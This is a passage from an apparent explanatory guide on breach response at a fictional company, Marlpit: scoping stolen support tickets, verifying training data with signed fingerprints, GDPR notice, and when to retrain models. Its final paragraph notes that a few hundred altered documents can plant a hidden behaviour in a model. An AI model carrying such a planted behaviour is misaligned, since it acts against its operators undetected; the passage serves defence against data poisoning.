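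Without a read log, Marlpit would have to assume that the intruder took all 36,000 raw tickets and 1.5 million cleaned ones that the account could open. The log lets it start from the 12 files, which hold about 14,400 raw tickets. But the account had also opened three other export files since Thursday, and the log can't show whether the engineer or the intruder opened them. The manager counts them as stolen, bringing the total to 18,000 tickets. The account had not opened the corpus in that time.

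### Checking for changes

The engineer's account could also write to the training corpus, so Marlpit has to find out whether the intruder changed anything. After each nightly update, a separate machine computes a fingerprint of every file in the corpus and signs the list of fingerprints with a key that the data laptop can't reach. If a file's current fingerprint differs from the signed one, somebody has changed the file since the list was signed.

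A matching signature doesn't prove that the data was clean when the machine signed it. The intruder could have altered tickets on Friday afternoon, and the machine would have signed them that night. The last version Marlpit can trust is therefore Wednesday's. The engineers restore it and export the tickets from the five later nights from the helpdesk system again. They clean these tickets, about 6,000 in all, with Wednesday's version of the script, because the account could change the script too.

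### Notifying people and customers

Under the GDPR, Marlpit has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to tell the regulator, and the first report can be incomplete. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high, which it almost certainly is when gate codes and holiday dates are stolen together.

Marlpit writes to the customers in the 15 files. Business customers may have contracts with shorter deadlines for notice. The letter lists what each ticket contained, so that people know whether to change a gate code or ask a neighbour to watch the house. It also says the investigation is continuing, because early reassurance can turn out to be wrong. Notion found this when Fireworks' first notice mentioned only a small set of data.

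### Whether to retrain

Theft alone does not change a model, so it is no reason to retrain. If an evaluation set is stolen, it needs new questions. Retraining becomes necessary when a model may have learned from altered data.

Marlpit's ticket sorter trains every night, so every version since Thursday is suspect. The engineers put Wednesday's version back into service and train a new one on the restored corpus, which takes one night. The assistant doesn't need retraining because its last fine-tuning run was weeks before the intruder arrived.

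The decision is much harder for a company whose model took months to train. A few hundred altered documents may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and tests can find only behaviours that somebody thought to test for. If the company has signed versions of its data, it can compare them with what the model trained on and may be able to rule out changes during the intrusion. Without them, it must either pay for another training run or keep using a model it can't fully trust.
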